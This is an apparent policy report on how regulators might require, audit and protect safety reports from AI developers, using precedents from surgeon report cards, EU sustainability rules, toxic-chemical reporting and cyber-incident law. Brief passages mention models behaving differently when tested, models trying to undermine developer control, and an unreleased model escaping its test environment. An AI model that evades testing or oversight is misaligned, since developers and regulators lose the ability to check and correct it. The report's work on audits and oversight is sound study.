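Even an honest report can change how a company works. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) considered a worker with several tasks, only some of which her employer can measure. The more he rewards her for the measured tasks, the more time she takes from the others. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, will spend less of the day encouraging curiosity. Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that when an important task can't be measured, the employer may do best to pay a flat wage. The argument depends on the tasks competing for the worker's time. If work on one also helps with another, measuring one does less harm and may do good.

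Safety researchers at AI developers are scarce, so their tasks probably compete for their time. If a regulator compares companies on ten measures, each company will put its best people on those ten, which is partly the purpose of the measures. But a danger not on the list may then get less attention than it would have with no list. A longer list leaves fewer dangers unmeasured and is harder for companies to prepare for. A regulator that wants a short list can reduce the problem by attaching milder consequences to the results, but this also makes the list less useful for enforcement.

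A long list has a different weakness, because every loosely defined measure gives the company another chance to choose a favourable method. METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models shows how much the result can depend on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main result as 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other choices in the analysis produce anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. A company that had to report a single number could defend one that suggests almost no change or one that looks alarming.

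Companies have a lot of choice in how they design safety tests. VentureBeat's *OpenAI-Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic as saying that designing simulated scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom". If a company had to report fifty measures without fixed methods, it would have this freedom on each one. The useful number of required measures may therefore depend on how many measures officials can define precisely and keep up to date.

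A uniform reporting duty helps candid companies. If the law makes every developer search its old logs as thoroughly as OpenAI did, a company no longer loses standing by being candid. Reporting still gives away some information that helps rivals, but each company also learns from the others, as far as competition law allows. The company with the biggest lead gains the least from this exchange and has the most reason to resist it.

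### Surgeons and their report cards

Hospitals face these pressures too. Around 1990, New York began to publish death rates after heart bypass surgery, first for hospitals and then for individual surgeons, and Pennsylvania soon did the same. A surgeon can lower her death rate by operating better or by turning away the patients most likely to die.

Schneider and Epstein (1996) surveyed heart specialists in Pennsylvania about the published reports. Sixty-three percent of the surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on the most severely ill patients, and 59 percent of the cardiologists said it had become harder to find surgeons for such patients. These are opinions from doctors with an interest in discrediting the scheme, but Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, found the same pattern in the records of elderly patients. Compared with other states,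 bypass operations in New York and Pennsylvania increased after the reports began, but the patients who received them were healthier. Costs rose, and sicker patients did worse.

Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998) had studied elderly patients in New York and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Fewer patients left the state for surgery than before, and heart attack patients were more likely to get a bypass. Deaths within 30 days of the operation fell by 33 percent, compared with 19 percent nationally. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, since an increase in operations doesn't show that the sickest patients got them. The later study deserves more weight on that question because it compared how ill the patients were. The fall in deaths in New York is an encouraging sign that surgery became safer for the people who had it, although deaths would also fall if surgeons had started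 to choose easier cases.

Surgeons could also make their patients look sicker on paper. *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (Green and Wintfeld, 1995) reports that the share of New York's bypass patients with a record of chronic lung disease more than doubled between 1989 and 1991. The state adjusted death rates for such conditions, so each extra diagnosis improved a surgeon's result. Some of the increase was probably better record keeping, but people can still exploit the data used to make comparisons fair.

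An AI developer can avoid reporting a bad result by skipping a test that its model would probably fail, or by deciding that a release is too minor to report on. In April 2025 OpenAI decided for itself that GPT-4.1 didn't need a system card, and released the model without one. The company told TechCrunch that the card was unnecessary because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, and that may have been right.

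### What developers have chosen to publish

Before the state laws, developers differed widely in what they reported and when. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven companies in its AI Safety Index of July 2025 and found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported substantive tests for capabilities that could help with large-scale harm, such as bioterrorism. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card for it about three weeks later, while xAI released Grok 4 in July and its model card in August.

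Companies also differed in which versions of their models they let outsiders test. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that outside organisations had tested early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for release. It reported their findings "where possible and relevant", which leaves the choice to OpenAI. A result from an early version isn't comparable with one from a rival that lets outsiders test only the finished model.

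One way to get comparable results is to have the same people examine several companies. For its METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026)|

METR asked several rival developers for the same things: their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and non-public facts about how they used and monitored AI. It then wrote a private report for each company and a joint one for the public. Each company approved which of its non-public facts could be published, so METR could standardise the questions but not the published answers.

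The best-documented example of a flattering report is Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, because METR read both the public and the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares their wording. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators.

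The statement "Not yet by a factor of 2" is true if the factor is 1.97, but most readers would guess a lower number. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

It isn't clear which way competition pushed Anthropic here. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would probably welcome faster progress, while a regulator would worry about it. Unravelling depends on everyone agreeing about what counts as good news, but AI developers report to audiences that disagree about this.

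### What an auditor has to see

A verification audit could catch both false answers and true but misleading ones, but only if the auditor can see how the company produced them. To verify a test result, she needs the version of the model the company tested, the test's code and settings, and every run, including those the company left out. To verify a count of incidents, she needs the logs, a list of where models were running, and the rules staff used to decide what to count. She also needs to talk to staff, who can tell her what she has overlooked.

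External testers need more than access to the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and that many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

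Auditing safety measures takes a lot of work. METR's study of the pace of progress at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. Apollo plans to put six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims about whether models try to undermine their developer's control. That is roughly six months of one person's time for METR's study and for each of Apollo's claims. At that rate, auditing ten measures at five developers would take one person 25 years, and few people are qualified to do it.

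Most measures should take much less work to verify than these questions. An auditor could check the number of outside evaluators against contracts and access records in a day or so. But the measures most informative about danger are likely to take the most work. Auditors can hand some of the reading to AI, as METR and Redwood Research did with the Hugging Face records. However, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, found that the AI agents' analyses often missed key details, or were wrong or overconfident.

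### Checking a few answers at random

The auditor can discourage false answers without checking every answer. If a company doesn't know which ones she will check, it has to weigh the gain from a false answer against the expected penalty, which is the probability of a check multiplied by the penalty. Suppose she has time to check five answers, a check always exposes a false answer, and the company would gain $1 million from giving one.

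| Answers on the list | Chance that she checks a given answer | Penalty that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | $1 million |
| 10 | 50% | $2 million |
| 25 | 20% | $5 million |
| 50 | 10% | $10 million |

With the same auditing staff, a longer list makes each false answer safer to give. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would amount to an expected $100,000 for one false answer on a list of 50, which a company with revenue in the billions could ignore. Bad publicity would probably cost it more than the fine, though. A company that lies repeatedly is also more likely to be caught. If five of the 50 answers are false, the auditor has a 42 percent chance of finding at least one, and if ten are false, the chance is 69 percent.

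The calculation is too optimistic because real checks miss some false answers. If a check exposes only half of them, the penalties in the table have to double. But a company that fears a large fine for an honest mistake will have its lawyers write answers too vague to be wrong, which is another reason to ask for numbers and yes-or-no answers instead of prose.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, with access like an employee's and the right to publish key findings without editorial control. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. By 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which cites two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators would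 carry secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this account did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports.

Anthropic then gave METR fairly strong terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them.

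Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, needs approval to publish. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter from evaluators, who argued that nobody should assess a company they have other significant business with.

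OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study or test AI models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff were to have six weeks from early December to examine OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, the kind OpenAI mainly blamed for the Hugging Face attack. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not to any government.

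Apollo can interview OpenAI-approved staff, but can't publish what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and concludes that the programme is welcome but falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The same story, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), includes OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

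An agreed scope also weakens deterrence. A random check works only if the company has to be ready for any of its models or records to be examined. When OpenAI and an evaluator agree in advance which ones the evaluator will see, OpenAI knows that the rest won't be checked.

Deeper access has so far led to heavier redaction. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's internal report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw far more, including unpublished data on models and training. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, but not their main conclusions. METR began this study before the embedded programme, under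 separate terms.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his full statement, in which he said the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks. Both reasons may be sound, but an outsider can't tell which redactions protect the public and which protect Anthropic's lead, and many probably do both.

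Evaluators who depend on an invitation may also soften their reports. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation but spent six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. They stood by their findings but acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Illinois's audit duty will remove part of this pressure in 2028 because large developers will have to hire an auditor, but they will still choose which one.

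## What happened when company reporting lists were shortened

Governments have sometimes required companies to report a long list of items and later shortened it. The European Union cut its list of sustainability disclosures in 2026, too recently for anyone to know the results. In 2006, the United States began letting thousands of factories report less about toxic chemicals, but Congress reversed the change in 2009.

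### Europe's sustainability standards

An EU directive that entered into force in January 2023 requires large companies to report on how they affect the environment and society, and on how environmental and social matters affect their business. The requirement was to apply in stages, and the first companies reported on 2024. The European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) list the data points to report. Mondaq's *Simplification In Action*, a law firm's note, puts the original number at "well over 1,000".

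The Commission says the new standards have over 60 percent fewer mandatory data points and over 70 percent fewer data points in total, according to Mondaq's *Revised ESRS And Voluntary Sustainability Reporting Standards Become Final* (2026). The exact number of data points was still provisional when the text became final. EFRAG, the association that drafts the standards for the Commission, had asked for corrections to its list of data points by 23 October and planned a final version by the end of the year.

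The legislators told the Commission to remove the data points that mattered least for general reporting, prefer numbers to prose, separate mandatory from voluntary items, and make the standards more consistent with other EU laws and global standards. EFRAG drew on experience by comparing the reports for 2024, studying the questions companies had sent in, interviewing some of those companies and running two field tests. EFRAG says more than 700 respondents took part in its public consultation.

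Optional items were the easiest to remove. EFRAG's proposal dropped all of them, according to EY (2026). If the mandatory data points fell by 61 percent and the total by 70 percent, about 230 of every 1,000 original data points were optional. Companies could already skip the optional ones, so removing them saved little work, and 61 percent is the better measure of how much the proposal cut reporting.

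A company has to report even a mandatory data point only if it is *material*, meaning roughly that it concerns a significant effect of the company or a significant risk or opportunity for it. EFRAG had written that companies were "not required to" report immaterial information. The Commission changed this to "shall not", with a few exceptions, and clarified that companies generally need not assess every possible impact individually. Reports will be shorter, but a reader who finds nothing on a topic has to trust the company's judgment that there was nothing important to report. Under such a rule, an AI developer could leave out warning signs like those OpenAI missed or failed to act on before the attack on Hugging Face.

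According to the memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026), EFRAG expected companies to save an average of 34 percent of their reporting costs from 2027 to 2031, or about €3.7 billion. Including their suppliers' savings, the total was €4.7 billion. Cutting 61 percent of the mandatory data points would therefore save only about a third of the cost, and some of that saving comes from other changes, such as longer transition periods. A company with a shorter list still needs staff, software and an outside check, and the deleted items may have been among the easier ones to report. These estimates are forecasts for EFRAG's draft, which the Commission later changed.

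EFRAG gave no comparable figure for what readers would lose. Because the effects on investors and the public are hard to quantify, it described them mainly in words, and it concluded that they would not be significant. The Commission also consulted the European Central Bank and the EU's supervisors for banking, insurance and securities markets, but its memorandum does not set out their opinions.

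Most of the changes the Commission then made gave companies more freedom. They may omit information that could seriously harm their commercial position, and they have an extra year before they must report the expected financial effects of sustainability risks. A bank that lends to a company, or an official who supervises the bank, could reasonably object to both changes, since those effects directly affect whether the company can repay its loans. One change was stricter, requiring a company that reports a climate plan to say so if its targets are incompatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C.

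The EU also reduced the number of companies that must report, to only those with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million, according to ACTMedia's *Fewer Companies Must Report Under CSRD, but ESG Data Isn’t Going Away* (2026). Mondaq's *CSRD Simplification Takes Shape* (2026) describes a limit on the information these companies may request from suppliers with 1,000 employees or fewer. Without this limit, the exempt suppliers might have had to answer many of the same questions for their customers.

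The European Parliament and the Council raised no objection before their scrutiny period ended on 4 September 2026 (Linklaters, 2026). The EU published the standards in its Official Journal on 21 September, and they enter into force on 10 November, according to Mondaq's *EU Finalizes Streamlined ESRS And New Voluntary Reporting Standard* (2026). Companies must use them for financial years beginning in 2027 or later and may use them a year early. The first shortened reports will therefore appear in 2027, and most will follow in 2028.

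### The long and short forms for toxic chemicals

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. After further leaks at a similar plant in West Virginia, Congress passed a law in 1986 that requires American facilities to report the toxic chemicals they release. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes these reports in the Toxics Release Inventory. A total of 23,461 facilities filed nearly 90,000 forms for 2005, according to *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress.

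A facility normally files a long form, Form R, for each chemical it uses above a certain amount. On it, the facility reports how many pounds it released into the air, into water, onto land or underground, and how many it recycled, treated or burned for energy. The short form, Form A, identifies the facility and the chemical but contains no quantities. By filing it, the facility certifies that its total waste of the chemical was below a limit, which was 500 pounds a year from 1995, so the public learns only a range. EPA did not allow the short form for chemicals such as lead and mercury, which persist in the environment and build up in the body.

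EPA planned three rounds of cuts. In 2005 it removed fields that were redundant or seldom used, and filled in others from a registry it already kept. The third round would have let facilities report every other year, but EPA abandoned the idea after strong objections.

The second round was EPA's *Toxics Release Inventory Burden Reduction Final Rule* (2006), which let more facilities use the short form. For most chemicals, it raised the limit to 5,000 pounds of total waste, of which the facility could release no more than 2,000. For persistent chemicals other than dioxins, a facility could use the short form if it released nothing and recycled, treated or burned no more than 500 pounds.

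EPA calculated that 6,670 facilities would become eligible to replace 11,861 long forms with short ones. If they replaced all of them, they would save 123,404 hours and $5.9 million a year, or about 18 hours per facility. The loss of information looked tiny because the affected forms accounted for 5.7 million pounds of releases, 0.14 percent of the national total.

### What the national total hid

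GAO examined how the same change would affect people living near the facilities. It estimated that 22,200 long forms, or 28 percent, could now become short ones. About 10,500 of these were already eligible under the old limit, so the new rule accounts for only a little more than half. Still, 3,565 facilities would no longer have to report any quantities, and residents of 64 counties might get no detailed information about any toxic release.

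The limit applied to each chemical separately, so a facility that released many chemicals could leave a large total unreported. A petroleum terminal in Los Angeles County had reported releasing 13 chemicals, including benzene, each in amounts under 2,000 pounds. A facility like this could release almost 26,000 pounds in total without reporting any quantities.

The change also made it harder to compare one year with another. When a facility filed the short form, EPA entered the midpoint of the permitted range in its database. That midpoint rose from 250 pounds to 1,000 for most chemicals, so a plant that released 100 pounds every year would seem to have quadrupled its releases. A committee of EPA's Science Advisory Board warned that the data would no longer be comparable over time or between facilities.

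The estimated savings were in dispute too. EPA had estimated that, after its first year, a facility needed 14.5 hours to prepare a long form. The White House's Office of Management and Budget raised this to 25.2 hours for most chemicals and 47.1 for persistent ones, and raised the estimate for the short form as well. These revisions increased the estimated savings under an earlier version of the rule from about 62,000 hours to 158,000. GAO found that the higher figures relied on outdated data, and that newer engineering estimates would reduce the estimated savings by about a quarter.

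EPA's free software, which guided companies through the form and checked their entries, had already saved them more time than the new rule, without losing any data. According to GAO, EPA estimated that the software had cut the hours spent on certain reporting tasks by 15 percent, a saving worth about twice as much a year as the new rule's.

Few companies seem to have switched at first. *Chemical & Engineering News* (C&EN, 2008) reported that, according to EPA, use of the short form was 13 percent higher for 2006 than for 2005. Facilities had filed nearly 11,000 short forms for 2005, so the increase was about 1,400, compared with the 11,861 long forms that had become eligible. At EPA's average of about ten hours per form, companies saved roughly 15,000 hours that year instead of 123,404. They also withheld much less detail than critics had feared. More companies might have switched later,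 since the first reports were due only about six months after EPA issued the rule.

EPA had expected some eligible companies to keep using the long form, as nearly half did under the old limit. Some wanted to publicize their efforts to reduce pollution, and others found the form useful for tracking their own materials. A company also had to calculate its releases before it knew whether it qualified for the short form, and by then it had done much of the work for the long one.

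EPA received more than 100,000 comments on the proposal, and only about 30 commenters supported it. GAO recommended that EPA evaluate the costs and benefits more fully. When EPA refused, GAO suggested that Congress consider reversing the rule. According to EPA's *TRI Burden Reduction Rule*, Congress restored the old requirements in the Omnibus Appropriations Act of 2009. By then facilities had filed at least two years of reports under the looser limits, and restoring the long form did not fill the gaps in those years.

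### Fewer items, fewer reporters or less detail

The two cases include three ways of cutting a reporting duty. For each, the table shows the time saved and the information lost per affected report. The last column divides the information lost by the time saved, so a higher number is worse.

| Way to cut | Example | Time or cost saved | Information lost | Loss divided by saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
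| Fewer items | ESRS data points | 34% | 61% of mandatory data points | 1.8 |
| Fewer reporters | ESRS company thresholds | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Less detail below a threshold | Form A in place of Form R | 30% to about 65% | All quantities, replaced by a range | 1.5 to 3.3 |

Estimates of the time saved by the short form vary widely because the hours are disputed. By the official estimates, the short form took 20.5 hours for most chemicals and the long form took 29.6, a saving of about 30 percent. The engineering estimates imply about 12 hours for the long form, and a survey of nine facilities suggests four or five for the short form, which would save about 65 percent.

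Requiring less detail below a threshold therefore probably loses the most information for each hour saved, because the company still has to measure or estimate what it releases, but the public no longer gets the number. The comparison is crude because it treats all data points as equally useful and ignores the value of the range. EFRAG tried to remove the least useful data points, so the real loss from its cut should be smaller than 61 percent. Removing fields that duplicate other records, as EPA did in 2005, loses almost nothing.

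Exempting a whole company has the best ratio only because it also saves the fixed costs of reporting, such as training staff. Readers lose every answer from that company, including any that would have revealed a serious problem. This loss may be acceptable if the exempt companies and their effects are small.

The ranking changes if only the national total matters. The rule on toxic chemicals would have saved 3 percent of all reporting hours and lost detail on 0.14 percent of releases. That is an excellent trade-off for someone studying the whole country, but it was a poor one for someone living near the petroleum terminal. An AI regulator's position is closer to that resident's, because the regulator needs to know whether any one developer is in trouble, and good results at the others don't make up for it.

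### When there are only a few reporters

Small savings per company add up to a large total only when many companies report. If five AI developers each saved 18 hours a year, as the average facility did, the total would be about 90 hours. Even abolishing all the work in the 2024 federal proposal, about 333 hours a year per developer, would save the five only about 1,665 hours, less than one full-time employee works in a year. Total hours are a weak argument for a short list of AI measures. Better arguments are the time of the few specialists who can answer the questions, the quality of their answers and the risk of exposing secrets.

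Exempting one company loses a much larger share of the reports when few companies report. If a regulator exempts one of five AI developers, she stops getting reports from a fifth of the industry. The states already excuse developers with lower revenue from most duties, but revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. The size of a chemical release is at least related to the harm it can do.

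A short form for low-risk models would have the same weakness as Form A. A developer can't certify that a model is below a danger threshold without testing it, and the tests are usually the expensive part. The developer would save the work of writing up the results, but the regulator would lose the figures that show how close the model came to the threshold. The regulator could more safely start by cutting duplicate items, such as the company details that New York and Illinois each require.

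The reports also have different readers. Toxic release data are public, and many people depended on them. The tax authorities used them to find companies that owed a tax on ozone-depleting chemicals, and states used them to set fees and plan for emergencies. These users could explain what they would lose. When an AI developer reports confidentially to a state office, hardly anyone outside the office would notice if an item were dropped, so legislators would have to ask the officials who use the reports before cutting anything. EPA failed to do this even with its own offices. According to GAO, the proposal they reviewed in June 2005 did not include the higher limit for most chemicals, which senior managers added afterwards.

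## Who may see sensitive reports, and what that does to the list

Legislators can ask developers for more if fewer people see the answers. A developer can safely tell a government security team how somebody might get past its safeguards, but publishing the same answer would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. A list that works for confidential reports to a regulator may therefore be much too long for reports that the public or the company's rivals can read.

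### What disclosure can damage

Reports on training methods, computing power and the internal use of models can reveal trade secrets. The information is useful mainly to a few rivals, and it loses value as they catch up.

Reports that describe safeguards, monitoring or a break-in can expose weaknesses in a company's security. The danger lasts until the company fixes them, which may take a day, or much longer if a weakness comes from the model's training.

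Assessments of whether a model could help someone make a weapon can spread dangerous technical knowledge. A score reveals little, but the test questions and the model's best answers might amount to instructions. This harm falls on the public and lasts, because a method for making a germ more contagious will still work in ten years.

Incident reports and audit findings can also create legal liability, since an injured person could use them in court. Keeping them secret can make it harder for that person to win compensation they may deserve.

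A single report can carry several of these risks. A full account of the attack on Hugging Face, written in July, would have revealed an unreleased model, described the flaws that let it out of its test environment, and given evidence to anyone who wanted to sue OpenAI.

The harm from disclosure depends more on which items developers report than on how many. The seven basic items in California's release report, such as the languages a model supports, carry almost no risk. Adding one item, such as the prompts that got a model to help with a pathogen, could do more damage than everything else on the list. Shortening the list therefore protects secrets only if legislators remove the dangerous items. They can also ask for the same information in a less revealing form. For example, the percentage of agent activity that a company monitors reveals much less to an attacker than a description of the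 monitor, although an attacker who saw a very low percentage would know that an attack is worth trying.

### A first scheme for sorting readers

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) divides what developers know into three categories and proposes who should receive each. Only governments would receive information on development and deployment, such as training data and planned training runs. Governments, other developers and independent experts would receive information on risks and harms (including test results, incidents and near misses) and on mitigations (safeguards and internal governance).

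The paper's two worked examples, on cybersecurity and biosecurity, contain 25 items in total. Governments would see all 25, and rival developers would see 13.

A developer would receive other companies' information only if it contributed its own. This gives companies a reason to join and stops those that don't from benefiting. Because no company wants to expose itself alone, Kolt and colleagues also suggest that developers could pay a deposit and get it back in instalments for as long as they report in good faith.

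To be a suitable reader of sensitive reports, a government office needs secure systems, staff who understand the material, the power to act on it, and independence. A single office may not have all of these for every subject, so a developer might report on pathogens to a biosecurity agency and on hacking to a cybersecurity agency.

The scheme protects commercial secrets better than it contains dangerous knowledge. Rivals would not see a list of training hardware, but they and outside experts would see the results of tests on whether a model can help to weaponise biology. Kolt and colleagues partly correct for this by requiring experts to have very good security, and by suggesting that developers disclose dangerous capabilities to only some government bodies. They also admit that the categories overlap. A technique for making a model behave safely is a mitigation but also part of how the company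 trains its models, so it isn't clear whether rivals should see it.

### Questions about models used internally

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) applies similar reasoning to the models that developers use for their own research, engineering and testing. It includes publicly available models if the company gives them such privileged work. Its list has 15 questions in four categories.

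| Category (questions) | Benefit of disclosure | Risk of disclosure | Proposed protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities (4) | Shows how dangerous internal models may be and how fast they are improving | Reveals research strategy, and may push rivals to speed up | Delay publication, or give shares of computing power only to regulators and trusted evaluators |
| Usage (3) | Shows how far an accident could spread, for example if a model helps to train its successor | Reveals working methods, and invites criticism if humans check little | Publish the broad kinds of task and keep the details confidential |
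| Safety mitigations (3) | Shows whether safeguards exist and whether anyone has tried to defeat them | Helps attackers, and embarrasses a company with weak safeguards | Publish general training methods and send details of safeguards through secure channels |
| Governance (5) | Shows who may use the models, for what, and how the company reacts to bad behaviour | Embarrasses the company, and may discourage it from examining itself | Publish a summary and let outsiders review the rest in confidence |

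The governance answers carry another risk. A company that learns how little its competitors do may use this to excuse its own weak rules.

Charnock and colleagues think that a public summary plus confidential details can deal with most of these risks. That seems right for trade secrets and security. They acknowledge that it can't spare a company embarrassment when a regulator finds its practices inadequate, but finding inadequate practices is a large part of the regulator's job. They didn't estimate the staff time their list would need, although they expect setting up the first report to be most of the work.

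For companies that can't answer everything, they chose four priorities that they believe bring large benefits for little burden or risk:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond;
- how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones;
- which safeguards apply to internal models;
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.

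Only the last item in the short version requires a number. The full list also includes benchmark scores, the share of computing power that goes to internal models, scores on tests for misbehaviour, and the approximate number of staff with access. The short version omits all of these, so an official would have much less to compare. A legislator who picks the least sensitive questions may get mostly prose answers.

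Some weaknesses can't be found through any list of questions. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in Britain and the United States non-public versions of their safeguards, then used the testers' findings to strengthen them. A questionnaire would probably have missed these flaws, because the companies didn't know about them.

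### Four readers compared

| Reader | What the reader can do | Main danger | Suitable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Check claims and press for changes | Rivals and attackers read them too | Policies, percentages, closed incidents |
| A confidential regulator | Warn, compare and enforce | Liability and leaks | Common measures, incident reports, internal use |
| A specialist security body | Test safeguards and judge hazardous results | A leak would do great damage | Details of safeguards, weapons-related tests |
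| Other developers | Fix the same weakness in their own systems | Loss of trade secrets, and collusion | The weakness and its remedy, without training details |

Thirty questions could be acceptable if the public sees ten of the answers and a security body sees the five most dangerous. But a developer then has to write some answers twice. The versions can come to differ, as Anthropic's public and private estimates of its research speed did, so somebody has to be able to read both.

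### What the AI laws protect

In California, the public can't use the Public Records Act to obtain incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use, or reports from employees. The Legislature justified this by finding that releasing such records could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. This rule doesn't mention incident reports. The office or the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. A developer writing an incident report therefore can't know who will read it.

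Under SB 53, developers may redact the documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason allows, and keep the full text for five years. But the law doesn't require any official to compare the redacted version with the full one.

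Nothing in SB 53 stops the Attorney General from using a developer's own report against it. The law excuses a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time, but it doesn't protect a developer that accurately reports breaking a promise. This makes sense because enforcement is one of the law's purposes, but it gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the four entries as brief as they can.

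New York's quarterly summaries are confidential too, as Charnock and colleagues note. The state's general freedom of information law also lets agencies withhold trade secrets and business records whose release would substantially injure a company's competitive position.

In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information and to secure the data they hold. They may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The restriction on requests limits the length of the list, although officials decide what is necessary. Article 78 also names investigations among the interests that confidentiality must protect, so it doesn't promise companies immunity.

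### The federal law on cyber incidents

Congress gave companies much stronger protection in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). The law will require companies in sectors such as energy and health care to report serious cyber incidents to the federal agency CISA within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24 hours.

The U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* lets federal officials use the reports only for listed purposes, such as stopping cyber threats, preventing death or serious economic harm, and prosecuting the attackers. No federal, state, local or tribal government may use information obtained solely from a report to regulate or punish the company that filed it, unless that government has expressly agreed to accept these reports in place of the ones it requires.

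Federal and state public-records laws don't apply to the reports. A company keeps its legal privileges and trade secret protection when it files, and nobody can sue it merely for filing. Courts can't admit as evidence the report or any draft that the company wrote only to prepare it, but they can still demand logs and emails that the company created for other reasons.

CIRCIA mostly covers victims of attacks, whereas an AI developer that reports an incident may have caused it. In an AI law, a ban on using the report in enforcement would be hard to justify to the people harmed, and could let the developer avoid a fine by reporting promptly. The rule on evidence is easier to defend, because an injured person can still use the logs in court. Kolt and colleagues favour legal protection for companies that report, partly because a duty to disclose test results might otherwise deter them from testing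 rigorously.

We can't yet tell from CIRCIA whether protecting reports makes companies more candid, because more than four years after Congress passed it, nobody has had to file a report under it. CISA sent its final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, after missing a September target, and the review was still open on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Companies had complained about the proposed rule's scope, cost and overlap with other reporting duties. The final rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

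CISA has added detail to its existing reporting form, which federal civilian agencies must file and other organisations may. On the new version, filers describe attackers' methods in a standard vocabulary so that analysts can spot connections between incidents.

### Why totals give companies away

CISA must remove the victim's name before it shares what it learned with the public or other companies. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) gives an estimate of about 316,000 organisations that the proposed rule would cover. Removing names can work well with that many organisations, but it works badly with five AI developers because readers can more easily guess which one was the victim.

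Suppose two companies report incidents and an official publishes only the total of seven. The company that reported five can subtract its own figure and learn that its rival reported two. With three companies, none can do this alone, but any two that share their figures can work out the third company's.

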